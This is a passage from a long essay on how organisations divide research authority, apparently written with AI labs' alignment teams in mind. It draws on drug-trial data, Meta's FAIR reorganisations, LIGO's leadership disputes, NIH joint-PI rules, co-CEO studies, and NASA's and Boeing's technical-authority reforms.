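| Candidates in Phase I | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45.3%) | 28 (50.9%) | 31 (75.6%) |
| Of these, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (34.9%) | 7 (25.0%) | 1 (3.2%) |

The well-funded young companies took three quarters of their candidates into Phase II, but only one of those 31 drugs reached Phase III in the time allowed. Tumours shrank in 12 percent of patients in the mature firms' Phase II trials and about 6 percent in the trials of all early-stage firms. Of the drugs that had moved quickly to Phase II, regulators eventually approved 28.6 percent of the mature firms' candidates and 8.5 percent of the early-stage firms'.

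Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that young companies accepted longer odds because they were trying for bigger breakthroughs. Their drugs were about as novel as the others, and the difference remained after allowing for novelty and market size. The drugs that young companies brought to market averaged $12.7 million in first-year sales, compared with $99.7 million for mature firms, though the young companies' average is based on only seven launches. Most of the young companies' candidates had a partnership with a large drug company, but this made little difference to whether they went on to Phase II.

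The case for a causal reading is reasonable but incomplete. Nobody assigned drugs to companies at random, and the model does not distinguish a manager who is protecting a job from one who sincerely overrates the drug. Experience may also matter. Guedj and Scharfstein cite a study by Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira that found a similar pattern and attributed it to large firms learning how to run trials. *A Breath of Fresh Air?*, which analyses more than 3,000 drug projects from 1980 to 1994, notes that companies choose which compounds to test partly for commercial reasons, such as likely profit. A drug that a large firm abandoned therefore wasn't necessarily a bad one.

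A team that exists to launch one model is like the young drug company. Its leaders have a strong incentive to believe that the next stage is worth reaching, so someone with less to lose should decide whether the test results are good enough.

The study complicates the case for a protected alignment budget. The young companies with cash had money that nobody could easily take away, which is what safety teams tend to ask for, and they had the worst record of the three groups. A research lead who has spent years on one method may be just as slow to give it up. HHMI gave its scientists more freedom than most research leads could hope for, but outsiders with no stake in a particular project decided whether to renew their funding. An AI lab could do the same by guaranteeing an alignment team's budget for a fixed term and asking outside specialists to review it at the end.

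### FAIR's moves inside Meta

Meta's laboratory for fundamental AI research, FAIR, is an example of what can happen to a well-known scientist who keeps the title but not the line authority. Meta, then called Facebook, founded the laboratory in December 2013 and hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and pioneer of neural networks, to direct it. FAIR published most of its work and had considerable freedom to choose its research questions.

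In January 2018 LeCun stopped running FAIR and became Facebook's chief AI scientist. This was in effect the top of a technical career track, with the freedom and limits of such a role. Jérôme Pesenti, who had worked on IBM's Watson, joined as vice-president of AI, responsible for both FAIR and the group that applied AI to products. Joelle Pineau later led FAIR.

In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organisation and moved many of the teams into product groups. FAIR went to Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and smart glasses, and Pesenti left. The Responsible AI team, which worked on problems such as unfair treatment of groups of users, moved to a social impact group.

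ChatGPT came out five months later. In February 2023 FAIR researchers released the first version of Llama, Meta's large language model. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced a separate product group for generative AI, which took over later versions of Llama. In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had split up the Responsible AI team. Most of its members moved to the generative AI group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said the members would continue to support responsible AI work across the company.

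In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR again, bringing it closer to the generative AI group under the chief product officer, Chris Cox. Pineau left in May 2025, and Rob Fergus, who had helped found FAIR, returned to lead it. At the end of June Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams, including FAIR, into a new organisation called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Alexandr Wang, until then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, became its head and Meta's chief AI officer. In July Shengjia Zhao, a former OpenAI researcher, became the new organisation's chief scientist, while LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR.

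FAIR had now changed divisions three times in about three years. In October 2025 Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from its AI organisation. The cuts affected FAIR but not the new group building Meta's most advanced models. The next month LeCun announced plans to leave at the end of the year and start a company to develop world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves. By early 2026 he was executive chairman of that company, AMI Labs.

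LeCun's position did protect FAIR's work on an alternative to large language models. He had argued publicly for years that these models would not lead to human-level intelligence, and FAIR kept working on world models even as Meta spent more and more on language models. It released a new world model, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, the month Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs. A less famous scientist might not have been able to keep that work going for so long.

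One case can't show that FAIR weakened because authority was divided. Competition from OpenAI and Google would have put pressure on any long-term research laboratory at Meta, and a director with full line authority could have lost the same arguments or been replaced. In its announcements, Meta described reporting lines but disclosed little about money or compute, so it isn't possible to tell how much FAIR lost at each move. FAIR was not an alignment team, but its history is relevant because much of its research, like much alignment research, had no immediate use in a product.

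### What a scientific head can protect without a budget

A respected scientist with no budget can still choose questions, set standards for the work and attract people who want to do it. The scientist can also object in public, and a company that depends on its reputation among researchers has to take some notice. These powers work best on research that a few people can do with the machines they already have.

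Alignment research often needs more than that. A scientific head without a budget can't stop an executive from moving the team to another division, lending its researchers to a launch or cutting its positions, and can't promise a new recruit that compute will be available next year. The scientist can resign in protest, but can use that leverage only once. In terms of the five powers, the scientist can choose the questions only while whoever allocates people and compute agrees to supply them.

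Control over part of the budget would probably be enough. A research lead who could commit a fixed number of people and amount of compute for two years would not need to win every argument with a product team. Executives must not be able to quietly ignore that commitment, which is why OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute for one safety effort became so contentious.

Many managers would say the opposite, that researchers do better work when they are close to the product and depend on it. Some evidence supports this view. Yang and colleagues point out that the literature on central laboratories has studied research and almost ignored development, so these laboratories' good patent record doesn't show that their companies made better products. Lerner and Wulf found better patents where the head of research had a stake in the company's long-term success, the opposite of what the National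 Science Board had feared. Katz and colleagues found higher ratings among technical staff who had talked more with departments such as marketing and manufacturing.

The case for keeping researchers close to model developers is even stronger in safety work. A researcher who works alongside the people training a model can notice a problem while there is time to fix it, and learns which safeguards still work when real users try the model. A separate laboratory may spend years studying a danger that the company's models do not pose. On this view, Meta's decision to move most of its Responsible AI staff to the generative AI group could have made them more useful, because that group was building the models that most needed their attention.

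I would separate working closely with a product team from depending on it for money. -->

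## Shared leadership in academic science: LIGO and jointly led projects

A research lead who gains control of a budget may still have to share that control with other scientists. Three physicists shared control in this way in the early years of LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, and one of them came to believe that the project would fail unless the arrangement ended.

Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space caused by violent events such as black hole collisions. LIGO looks for them by sending laser light down two long tubes at right angles and comparing the distances it travels. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for LIGO, and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and MIT developed it together. It detected its first wave in September 2015, 31 years after the two universities agreed to build it. Much of the detail about its management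 comes from interviews that participants gave to Caltech's archives, often long after the events. The participants were unusually frank, and they sometimes contradicted one another.

### Three leaders who all had to agree

The 1984 agreement put Ronald Drever, Kip Thorne and Rainer Weiss jointly in charge, as Thorne and Weiss recall in *A Brief History of LIGO*. Colleagues called them the troika. Drever was an inventive experimenter whom Caltech had recruited from Glasgow. Thorne was a Caltech theorist, and Weiss, at MIT, had identified the sources of noise a detector would have to overcome.

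In his oral history, Weiss says that he and the NSF would both have preferred a single director, but that neither he, Thorne nor Drever could take the job. Weiss had the most experience of large projects, but LIGO's headquarters were at Caltech and Drever would not have accepted him. Thorne did not want the job, and Weiss thought Drever was hopelessly unsuited to it.

So they divided the duties. Drever took charge of the detector, while Weiss worked with a project manager on the sites and facilities. They agreed that Weiss and the manager could settle minor decisions, but any major decision needed all three scientists. Nobody defined "minor", and Drever wanted to be involved in everything. The rule undid most of the division of labour because each leader could block work that belonged to another.

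Stan Whitcomb left Caltech's group in 1985 and returned in 1991 as deputy director. In *Stanley E. Whitcomb* (2017), he explains that the project manager was supposed to do the practical work of design and construction under the supervision of all three. He thinks nobody could have succeeded in that position, because the manager was responsible for delivery but could not get a decision about what to deliver.

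One unsettled question was how light should travel in each arm of the detector. In a Fabry–Pérot design, the light builds up between two mirrors, while in a delay line it makes a fixed number of separate passes. According to Weiss, Drever would work through a question like this, reach the same conclusion as the day before, and start again the next morning. Whitcomb thinks Drever hated to close off any option. Keeping options open can be a virtue in a small laboratory, and several of Drever's ideas ended up in the final instrument. But LIGO needed a vacuum system several kilometres long, and nobody could design it without knowing what would go inside.

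The NSF kept paying for studies and prototypes but did not fund construction. In 1986, after the physicist Richard Garwin urged it to examine the project more closely, an NSF official asked Weiss to organise a review. All three leaders were formally answerable, but the NSF approached only Weiss because it thought he would respond. Weiss arranged the meeting without much consultation and asked the reviewers over dinner to recommend a single director. The panel endorsed the science and told the NSF to consider a construction proposal only once LIGO had a single director.

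### One director, and nobody to correct him

Rochus Vogt, a physicist and former provost at Caltech, became director in 1987 and quickly settled questions that the troika had left open for years. He chose the Fabry–Pérot design, which Weiss had opposed but later called a good decision. He also kept an argon gas laser when Weiss's group wanted a newer solid-state one, which Weiss considers a very bad decision. Between a third and a half of Weiss's group left.

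Vogt could enforce his choices because he controlled the money. When MIT's provost refused to commit anything to the project, the NSF sent all the funds through Caltech, and MIT became a contractor. In Whitcomb's more favorable account, Vogt used this power to pair a scientist from each university on a well-defined question, such as the best size for the mirrors, and the two groups gradually began to work as one.

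The 1989 construction proposal also handled technical risk more sensibly than the troika had. LIGO would first use proven technology to build detectors that might find gravitational waves, and later replace them with advanced ones that probably would. Thorne and Weiss believe the leap from the prototypes to the advanced detectors was too great for one step. The National Science Board, which oversees the NSF, approved construction in 1990.

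Vogt's weakness was that he could not tolerate supervision. Thomas Tombrello, who had proposed him for the job, says in *Thomas A. Tombrello* (1998) that he and the head of Caltech's physics division had wanted an oversight committee from the start, partly so that they could remove Vogt if necessary. Vogt did not want one, and Caltech did not create one until about the end of 1992. Vogt also resisted the NSF's plan to review the project every six months.

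By then Vogt and Drever were in open conflict. Vogt took the prototype detector away from Drever, and in July 1992 Drever lost his place in the project. Even as sole director, Vogt could not dismiss a professor himself, so he had to ask the head of the division to do it. Drever took a grievance to a faculty committee, and both men spent months documenting each other's faults. Drever gives his side in *Ronald W. P. Drever* (2018), which also covers his disagreements with Weiss and Thorne. Weiss and Whitcomb had both clashed with Drever, so their descriptions of him call for some caution.

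The participants disagree most about how much damage these years did. Barish, the particle physicist who succeeded Vogt, said in a 1998 interview that LIGO's design had not advanced from 1989 to 1994. He said it still used the gas laser, although every comparable project abroad had chosen solid-state lasers, and its control electronics were out of date. According to Barish, the NSF had released no construction money because LIGO had failed a technical review in 1992 and a management review in 1993. Whitcomb replies that the team had completed environmental studies, hired people and made progress on the vacuum system. He dates the management review to about the beginning of 1994 and says the NSF had not told the team that it had asked the reviewers to examine costs and schedules.

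Both agree that LIGO failed that review badly. The NSF forced Vogt out in January 1994, though Whitcomb also remembers the NSF insisting that the dismissal was Caltech's responsibility.

The choice of laser is probably the most useful detail for an AI lab, because it shows that a single scientific head can end a deadlock and still leave a team committed to the wrong method for years. Vogt could make a decision that the troika could not, but nobody under him was able to reopen it when the technology changed. Barish blamed an atmosphere in which outsiders saw nothing newer than the 1989 proposal and insiders did not debate it.

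### Barish separates construction from research

Barish took a month to accept the job and set conditions with the NSF. He asked for four years to build LIGO, another two and a half to make it work, and about $15 million extra, largely to hire stronger staff. The additional two and a half years meant the researchers did not have to show results as soon as construction ended.

Barish then organised construction much as an engineer would organise building a bridge, giving each person a superior, a defined task, a budget and a schedule. By Whitcomb's account, about 60 percent of the money went to facilities, 20 percent to the detector, and 10 percent each to research and development and to project controls. Barish also switched to solid-state lasers and replaced as much of the old electronics as he could with digital controls, so the stricter structure did not make the technology more conservative.

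Barish did not think the same structure would suit research. In CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020), he explains that a bridge stays as its builders designed it, while a physics experiment usually fails to do what its builders want and has to change. He therefore set up a research laboratory alongside the construction project, and in 1997 split LIGO into two bodies. The LIGO Laboratory runs the observatories and develops better instruments. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration coordinates the wider research and data analysis, and is open to scientists from other universities.

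Barish wanted outsiders to have the same scientific opportunities as people at Caltech and MIT, because good scientists would not join otherwise. Each group in the Collaboration commits to a programme of work, and in the early years the Collaboration checked every six months what each group had done. Barish appointed Weiss as the Collaboration's first spokesperson, and the members elected his successors. The Laboratory and the Collaboration were never completely separate, since the Laboratory also does research and its scientists belong to the Collaboration.

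The Collaboration's charter also provided for a committee of sceptics to examine any first detection. Joseph Weber had announced in the 1960s and 1970s that he had found gravitational waves, but nobody could confirm his claims, and the field suffered. Whitcomb co-chaired the committee when the 2015 signal arrived. Its members stayed out of the daily analysis and looked for errors that the analysts might have missed.

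The table shows how the five powers moved. The participants say little about pay, so that row relies partly on who employed whom.

| Power | Troika, 1984–87 | Vogt, 1987–94 | Barish's construction project, from 1994 | Laboratory and Collaboration, from 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | All three, on anything major | Vogt, with scientists' advice | Barish and his group leaders | Laboratory for instruments; Collaboration for wider research |
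| Allocating people and money | Each university, with a shared project office | Vogt, through Caltech | Barish, through group budgets | Laboratory director; outside groups for their own people |
| Setting pay and promotion | Universities | Universities for professors; Vogt for project staff | Universities for professors; Barish for project staff | Each institution for its own staff |
| Stopping work or a release | Any of the three could block a decision | Vogt could end a line of work | Barish could end a line of work | Laboratory director for instruments; sceptics examine a first detection |
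| Answering for the outcome | All three on paper; Weiss in practice by 1986 | Vogt | Barish, on agreed dates and costs | Laboratory for the facility; each group for its promised work |

The NSF could withhold money throughout, and it used that power against both the troika and Vogt.

Barish brought in new people, more money and a new timetable along with his new structure, so it is hard to tell how much the structure itself mattered. In *Growing Pains*, the sociologist Harry Collins connects LIGO's "sometimes traumatic organizational revolutions" to changes in its science and its political setting. On that reading, three equal leaders may have been workable for a few prototypes but not for a construction project costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Tombrello similarly thought the quarrel with Drever was a symptom of a deeper problem, that the group was too small and fragile for its next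 task. LIGO also had an unusually patient funder in the NSF, which paid for better detectors although the first ones searched until 2010 without finding a gravitational wave.

### What the NIH asks of joint leaders

The NIH lets several principal investigators lead one grant. Its policy, quoted in the University of Rochester's *NIH Multiple-PI Leadership Plan*, is that they "share equally the authority and responsibility for leading and directing the project". According to the NIH, adding a second leader does not make the first less accountable. Each is responsible for the whole project, so neither can excuse a failure by blaming the other.

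Under the rules in NIH's *Multiple Principal Investigators*, applicants for such a grant must submit a leadership plan. SIUE's *Multiple PD/PI Leadership Plan* sets out what belongs in it:

- why the project needs more than one leader
- how the leaders will communicate and make decisions about scientific direction
- who has which administrative, technical and scientific responsibilities
- how they will resolve conflicts
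- how they will divide the budget, if they intend to

Plans commonly have the leaders try to settle a dispute themselves before referring it to senior people at their institutions who have no part in the research. In a sample plan from UTHSC, each leader manages the money for one part of the project, and the leaders and their institutions must agree on any significant shift of funds. The NIH can make the budget division a term of the award. NIAID, the NIH's institute for allergy and infectious diseases, warns applicants that reviewers also consider the plan when they score the application.

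Writing such a plan would have helped the troika, because a reviewer would probably have asked what counted as a minor decision. The troika might still have failed, because senior university officials can rule on a disputed budget but are poorly placed to choose between two detector designs. An alignment team has the same difficulty if its co-leads disagree about whether a method works and the executive above them cannot judge the science. The co-leads would need to agree in advance on a technical referee they both trust.

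Joint leadership may also discourage scientists from changing course. An older NIAID guide, also called *Multiple Principal Investigators*, says researchers are more locked into their original proposal when another person is involved. Mario Capecchi did not need a partner's consent, so he could put nearly all his effort into the experiment his reviewers disliked. But a partner might also stop a scientist from wasting money on a hopeless idea.

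Some people named as joint leaders do not lead. Mount Sinai (2022) cautions its researchers about applications that named people too junior for the role, added senior scientists as a courtesy, or enlarged the leadership team only to justify paying more salaries. Such cases are a reason to check what each named leader actually decides, but they don't show how often joint leadership works. No published study appears to have compared the results of jointly led grants or research centres with those of similar ones under a single leader.

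### Paired chief executives

Management researchers have measured the effects of paired leadership at the top of companies, where profits and share prices make comparison easier. They have studied both co-chief executives, who hold the same job, and chief executives paired with a chief operating officer, who usually runs daily business and reports to the chief executive.

Krause, Priem and Love (2015), in *Who's in charge here?*, examined 71 pairs of co-chief executives at publicly traded US firms. Firms tended to perform better as the gap in power between the two executives widened, but performance fell when the gap became very large. Similarly, the teams of engineers that Katz and Allen studied had the lowest ratings when neither manager had more influence in the wider organisation.

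Research on small groups offers a possible reason. In studies described by Fortune (2020), Zhao and Greer found that powerful people who work together may start to fear losing influence and act against one another preemptively. Drever and Vogt seem to have done much the same.

However, companies do not appoint co-chief executives at random. Palmquist notes in *Who's the Boss* that some appoint them to keep both chief executives after a merger, and others because siblings have taken over a family business. A merged company could perform badly because the merger was a mistake, and its two leaders might also have equal power because neither side would give way. The data would then make equal power look harmful even if it had no effect.

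An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership gives more favourable figures. It reports that 87 public companies returned an average of 9.5 percent a year to shareholders under co-chief executives, compared with 6.9 percent for similar companies. Both results could be right, because these figures compare companies with and without co-chief executives, while Krause and colleagues studied which pairs do best. But successful companies may also be more willing to try an unusual arrangement.

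The evidence on chief operating officers conflicts more directly. In *CEOs who have COOs*, Hambrick and Cannella (2004) expected the arrangement to help in some circumstances, such as a fast-changing industry, but found almost no sign of this in a large ten-year sample. They found that chief executives with an operating officer delivered substantially lower performance than those without. Marcel (2009), in *Why top management team characteristics matter when employing a chief operating officer*, studied 153 firms in five industries and found that having an operating officer was strongly associated with higher performance.

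Hambrick and Cannella's results suggest why such comparisons are difficult. Chief executives who lacked experience in operations or in managing their firm were more likely to have an operating officer, and their companies might have done worse without one. AI labs probably make similar choices, giving a managerial partner to a scientist who dislikes managing or whose team has grown too large. If those teams then struggled, it would be easy, but possibly unfair, to blame the partner.

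### From companies to research teams

Company-level results are weak evidence about research teams. A chief executive who shares leadership controls the budget that the two leaders are arguing over, while the co-leads of an alignment team, like those of OpenAI's Superalignment team, may have to ask someone else for compute. Return on equity is also a very poor measure of whether a team chose good questions.

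The studies are most useful as a warning about co-leads with identical duties. Such leaders can check each other's judgement, but they need to know beforehand who decides when they disagree. For example, one could have the final say on staffing and the other on methods.

The co-leads would then have divided their duties, and LIGO's early years are the better guide to what can go wrong with that arrangement. The troika divided its duties sensibly but required everyone's consent for anything important. For the division to work, the co-lead in charge of methods must be able to choose a method over the other's objection, and someone outside the pair must be able to reopen the choice if the evidence changes.

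## NASA's separation of project management and technical authority

In the mid-2000s, after losing two space shuttles and fourteen astronauts, NASA gave technical authorities outside its projects the power to refuse approval. Official investigators blamed both losses partly on who had the power to decide.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rings would be too stiff to seal in time. The lowest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight had been 53°F, and soot had blown past a seal on that flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching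 below 53°F.

Witnesses told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall centre, then rejected Thiokol's reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice, so at that moment Thiokol had a veto in practice.

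Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice-president, said the company had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then reversed the recommendation. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

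Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, gave up his own veto because he was also a manager and his colleagues could ask him to think like one. He testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening it had slipped into trying to prove that they would fail. There was too little data from cold launches to prove either, so whichever side had to supply the proof would lose. Mason remembered the managers' discussion as calm and rational, and said NASA's remarks had made little difference to him, so pressure from the customer may not explain everyone's vote.

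Mulloy's position was also a problem, because he could waive a launch constraint on boosters that his project had to deliver on time. NASA placed such a constraint after an O-ring failed on a flight in 1985, and it should have stopped flights until someone dealt with the problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. The two levels of management above his centre did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

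### Columbia and the 3,233 waivers

The commission told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created a safety office in 1986, but it had no direct authority over safety work, and much of the money for that work still came from the programmes the office was supposed to check. Congressional auditors recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it.

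In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Foam had come off on earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. Engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to show that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that could have revealed the damage. Their 40-minute briefing became a three-minute item at the mission managers' meeting. Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its crew of seven.

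The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that the Shuttle Program controlled the schedule, budget, safety, technical requirements and waivers to those requirements. The program tracked 4,222 components whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed for ten years. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a component, so granting one was not necessarily reckless, but the managers who granted them also had launch dates to meet. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins".

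The programme also paid NASA's centres for its safety support, so the safety specialists' jobs depended on the people whose work they checked. One official at the Johnson centre advised the programme on safety and ran a review of the same work for headquarters.

Before the Columbia accident, nobody had properly tested how hard a blow from foam the panels on the wing's front edge could take. When investigators ran the test afterwards, a block of foam punched a hole about 16 inches (40 centimetres) across. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority to run such a test. This less famous failure is closer to the problem of safety research in an AI lab, because the shuttle programme chose the research questions as well as the launch dates, and nobody sponsored this test.

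The board recommended an independent technical authority that would write the technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would also do its own hazard analysis, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

The board modelled this on organisations with excellent records. The US Navy's reactor programme had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident, under directors who served at least eight years. The Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force, reported a 2.9 percent failure rate for launches it had verified, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. These figures can't show how much separate technical authority contributed. The board looked for what successful organisations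 had in common, but did not look for organisations that had separated technical authority and failed anyway. The Navy also trains its people intensively, and military and commercial launches may differ in many ways besides who checks them.

### A disputed waiver, step by step

An internal review at NASA agreed that the agency's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence. By 2007 NASA had settled on a system that separates programme authority, which covers cost, schedule and delivery, from three technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health. According to NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs*, each technical authority has its own reporting line to the Administrator, who heads the agency.

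The separation was less complete than the board had wanted, because some engineers had both a technical authority role and programme duties. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* barred these engineers from deciding a waiver unless another technical authority without programme duties agreed.

Suppose a project manager is preparing a capsule to carry astronauts. NASA requires engineers to test the thrusters at the highest temperature they will reach in flight, but a new analysis predicts that the thrusters will get hotter than they did in the tests. Repeating the tests would take four months, and the manager wants to launch in two.

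1. The manager asks for a waiver. Under NASA's *Waiver Process*, the request goes to the lead technical authority at the level where the project needs relief, in this case an engineer.
2. That engineer consults the other technical authorities affected, including safety, and makes sure that they settle any disagreement among themselves.
3. The engineer refuses the waiver. According to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, this decision binds the project. The manager can accept it and repeat the tests, or appeal.
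4. An appeal goes up one level on both sides. If the senior programme official and the senior technical official also disagree, it goes up again, and the Administrator settles it if nobody else can. An engineer who objects to a decision to fly can use the same route, which NASA (2020) renamed from "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent".
5. If the technical side eventually agrees to the flight, the manager formally accepts the remaining risk. Because the capsule carries people, NASA's rules also require the astronauts or their representatives to consent.

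In principle, NASA funds technical authority independently of project managers. NASA's *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) kept this model, but 15 years after the Columbia accident the agency was still finding out how much of its technical authority had protected funding. The follow-up, NASA's *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018), ordered staff to work out the minimum number of posts that needed such funding and to look for gaps, including in the health authority.

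The engineer's veto binds the project, but NASA's Administrator can overrule it. The system records who overruled the engineer. *NPR 8000.4C*, NASA's rulebook for managing risk, requires the acceptance of risk to be clear, transparent and definitive.

| Power | Shuttle Program before the Columbia accident | What the board proposed | What NASA adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Programme decided which hazards to study | Technical authority does its own hazard analysis | Mostly the programme; technical authorities review the case for a waiver |
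| Allocating people and money | Programme, including money for safety support | Headquarters funds the authority | Programme for its own work; independent funds for core technical authority posts |
| Setting pay and promotion | Centres, though programme money supported safety staff | Headquarters safety office has line authority over the programme's safety staff | Mostly managers outside the programme |
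| Stopping work or a release | Programme could waive its own requirements | Only the authority can grant a waiver | Authority can refuse; programme can appeal as far as the Administrator |
| Answering for the outcome | Programme manager for almost everything | Programme for cost and schedule; authority for technical requirements | Programme manager for the accepted risk; authority for its approval |

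### Starliner and the limits of a veto

The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, but this is weak evidence of improvement. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a two-in-three chance of completing another 22 safely.

Boeing's Starliner flight was a later and better documented test of this separation. The capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in June 2024 on a flight planned to last eight days. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward to dock. NASA eventually sent Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned in March 2025 on a SpaceX capsule.

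NASA commissioned an independent team to investigate Starliner in February 2025 and released the team's findings a year later. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the findings in detail. Tests before the first uncrewed flight in 2019 had already shown that the spacecraft's thrusters might get hotter than their qualified limits. Thrusters failed on both uncrewed flights. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem, and the investigators concluded that this misrepresented how serious the problem was.

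Twenty-one years after Columbia, NASA had a technical authority but still accepted much the same kind of unresolved problem as the manager in the hypothetical waiver. In the 66 interviews, some people felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. A similar reversal preceded both shuttle accidents. One person said that opposing the optimists was like "pushing a rock uphill". Roberto (2026) quotes the finding that leaders of the programme and of Boeing had communicated a "posture of risk acceptance" that divided the joint team.

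The investigators attributed the trouble partly to problems that a veto does not fix. NASA took a hands-off approach early in the programme, and Aerospace America reports that this left it without the knowledge to certify Starliner with confidence. An engineer with full authority to reject a thruster still needs to know how hot it gets. The programme also badly wanted a second company able to fly astronauts, so that NASA would not depend on SpaceX alone. This goal was reasonable, but it gave almost everyone in the programme a reason to want Starliner to fly.

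Even so, people who doubted the capsule eventually prevailed over those who wanted the crew to return in it. On the empty flight home, a crew module thruster failed, leaving only one working thruster to control one direction of movement. If that had failed too, a crew on board would have died. By several accounts, the meetings before the decision were miserable and included yelling, but NASA made the right choice.

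The independent safety panel that advises NASA changed its view of how the agency handled the Starliner mission. Tribou (2025) reported in *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* that the panel had commended the agency. By the end of 2025, the panel had found that for too long after Starliner docked, nobody was sure who owned the risk or who could make the decision. Panel member Charlie Precourt attributed this partly to NASA's failure to declare a mishap or a "high visibility close call", according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Either declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation.

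Part of the safety office's power depended on whether senior leaders gave the event a particular classification. They had strong reasons to hesitate while the astronauts were still in orbit and the programme was under scrutiny. A rule that classified the event automatically, for instance after the loss of a set number of thrusters, would have removed that choice.

NASA's summary of the panel's 2025 report lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with its workforce and the way it buys spacecraft. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* adds that budget cuts were about to leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960, and that buying flights as a service makes it less clear who is accountable for safety.

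In May 2026, NASA announced that its associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, would also be chief engineer, and that the mission directorates would report directly to the Administrator (NASA, 2026). Kshatriya holds the agency's top civil service post (SpacePolicyOnline, *NASA Announces Major Reorganization*, 2026), and the directors of NASA's centres report to him. The change gives engineering a more powerful leader who does not run the missions, but it also adds the chief engineer's job to a post that already has many other duties. Nobody can tell yet which effect will matter more.

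### Boeing moves its engineers

Boeing tried to solve a similar problem by changing who its engineers reported to. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software using faulty sensor data repeatedly pushed their noses down. At the time, Boeing's engineers reported mainly to the business leaders of the aircraft programmes, who were responsible for costs and deliveries. In September 2019, the company announced that engineers would report to its chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive.

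Boeing moved line authority from the project side of its matrix to the functional side. This goes further than NASA's veto, which applies only when a project asks for approval. An engineer whose career depends on the chief engineer can object to a design during routine work, long before anyone needs a waiver.

In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress published its review of Boeing's safety culture. It paid particular attention to the Boeing employees who approve designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator. The panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of this group's management had reduced the opportunities for managers to interfere or retaliate, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about salaries and who would be furloughed.

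Boeing's change therefore risked becoming what Katz and Allen called a paper matrix. The panel also found a disconnect on safety culture between senior management and the rest of the company, and confusion among employees about how to report concerns.

Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) includes survey results showing that employees' perceptions of interference improved between 2022 and 2025. This is encouraging, but employees may be careful about what they tell their employer, and Boeing adopted so many other reforms that the survey can't isolate the effect of the reporting lines. AviationPros' *Boeing releases 4th annual safety report* describes various changes Boeing made in response to the expert panel.

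The reform also covered only part of the company. In January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Improving the reporting line for design engineers does little to prevent such manufacturing errors. An AI lab could make the same mistake by protecting its alignment researchers while the people who train or deploy models still answer only to the head of the launch.

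### Objections to a technical veto

The obvious drawback of a veto is delay. Staff have to wait for approval, and the official who refuses it rarely has to explain the missed date to customers. While an AI lab waits, a rival might release a similar model, perhaps with fewer precautions. Supporters reply that a technical authority can prevent late arguments by joining a project early. The Aerospace Corporation begins its checks while engineers are still writing the design requirements, when changes are easy to make. Starliner also shows that leaving problems unresolved doesn't protect a schedule. Its launch date kept moving, so the programme spent 41 months of the five years before its crewed flight within six months of a planned launch.

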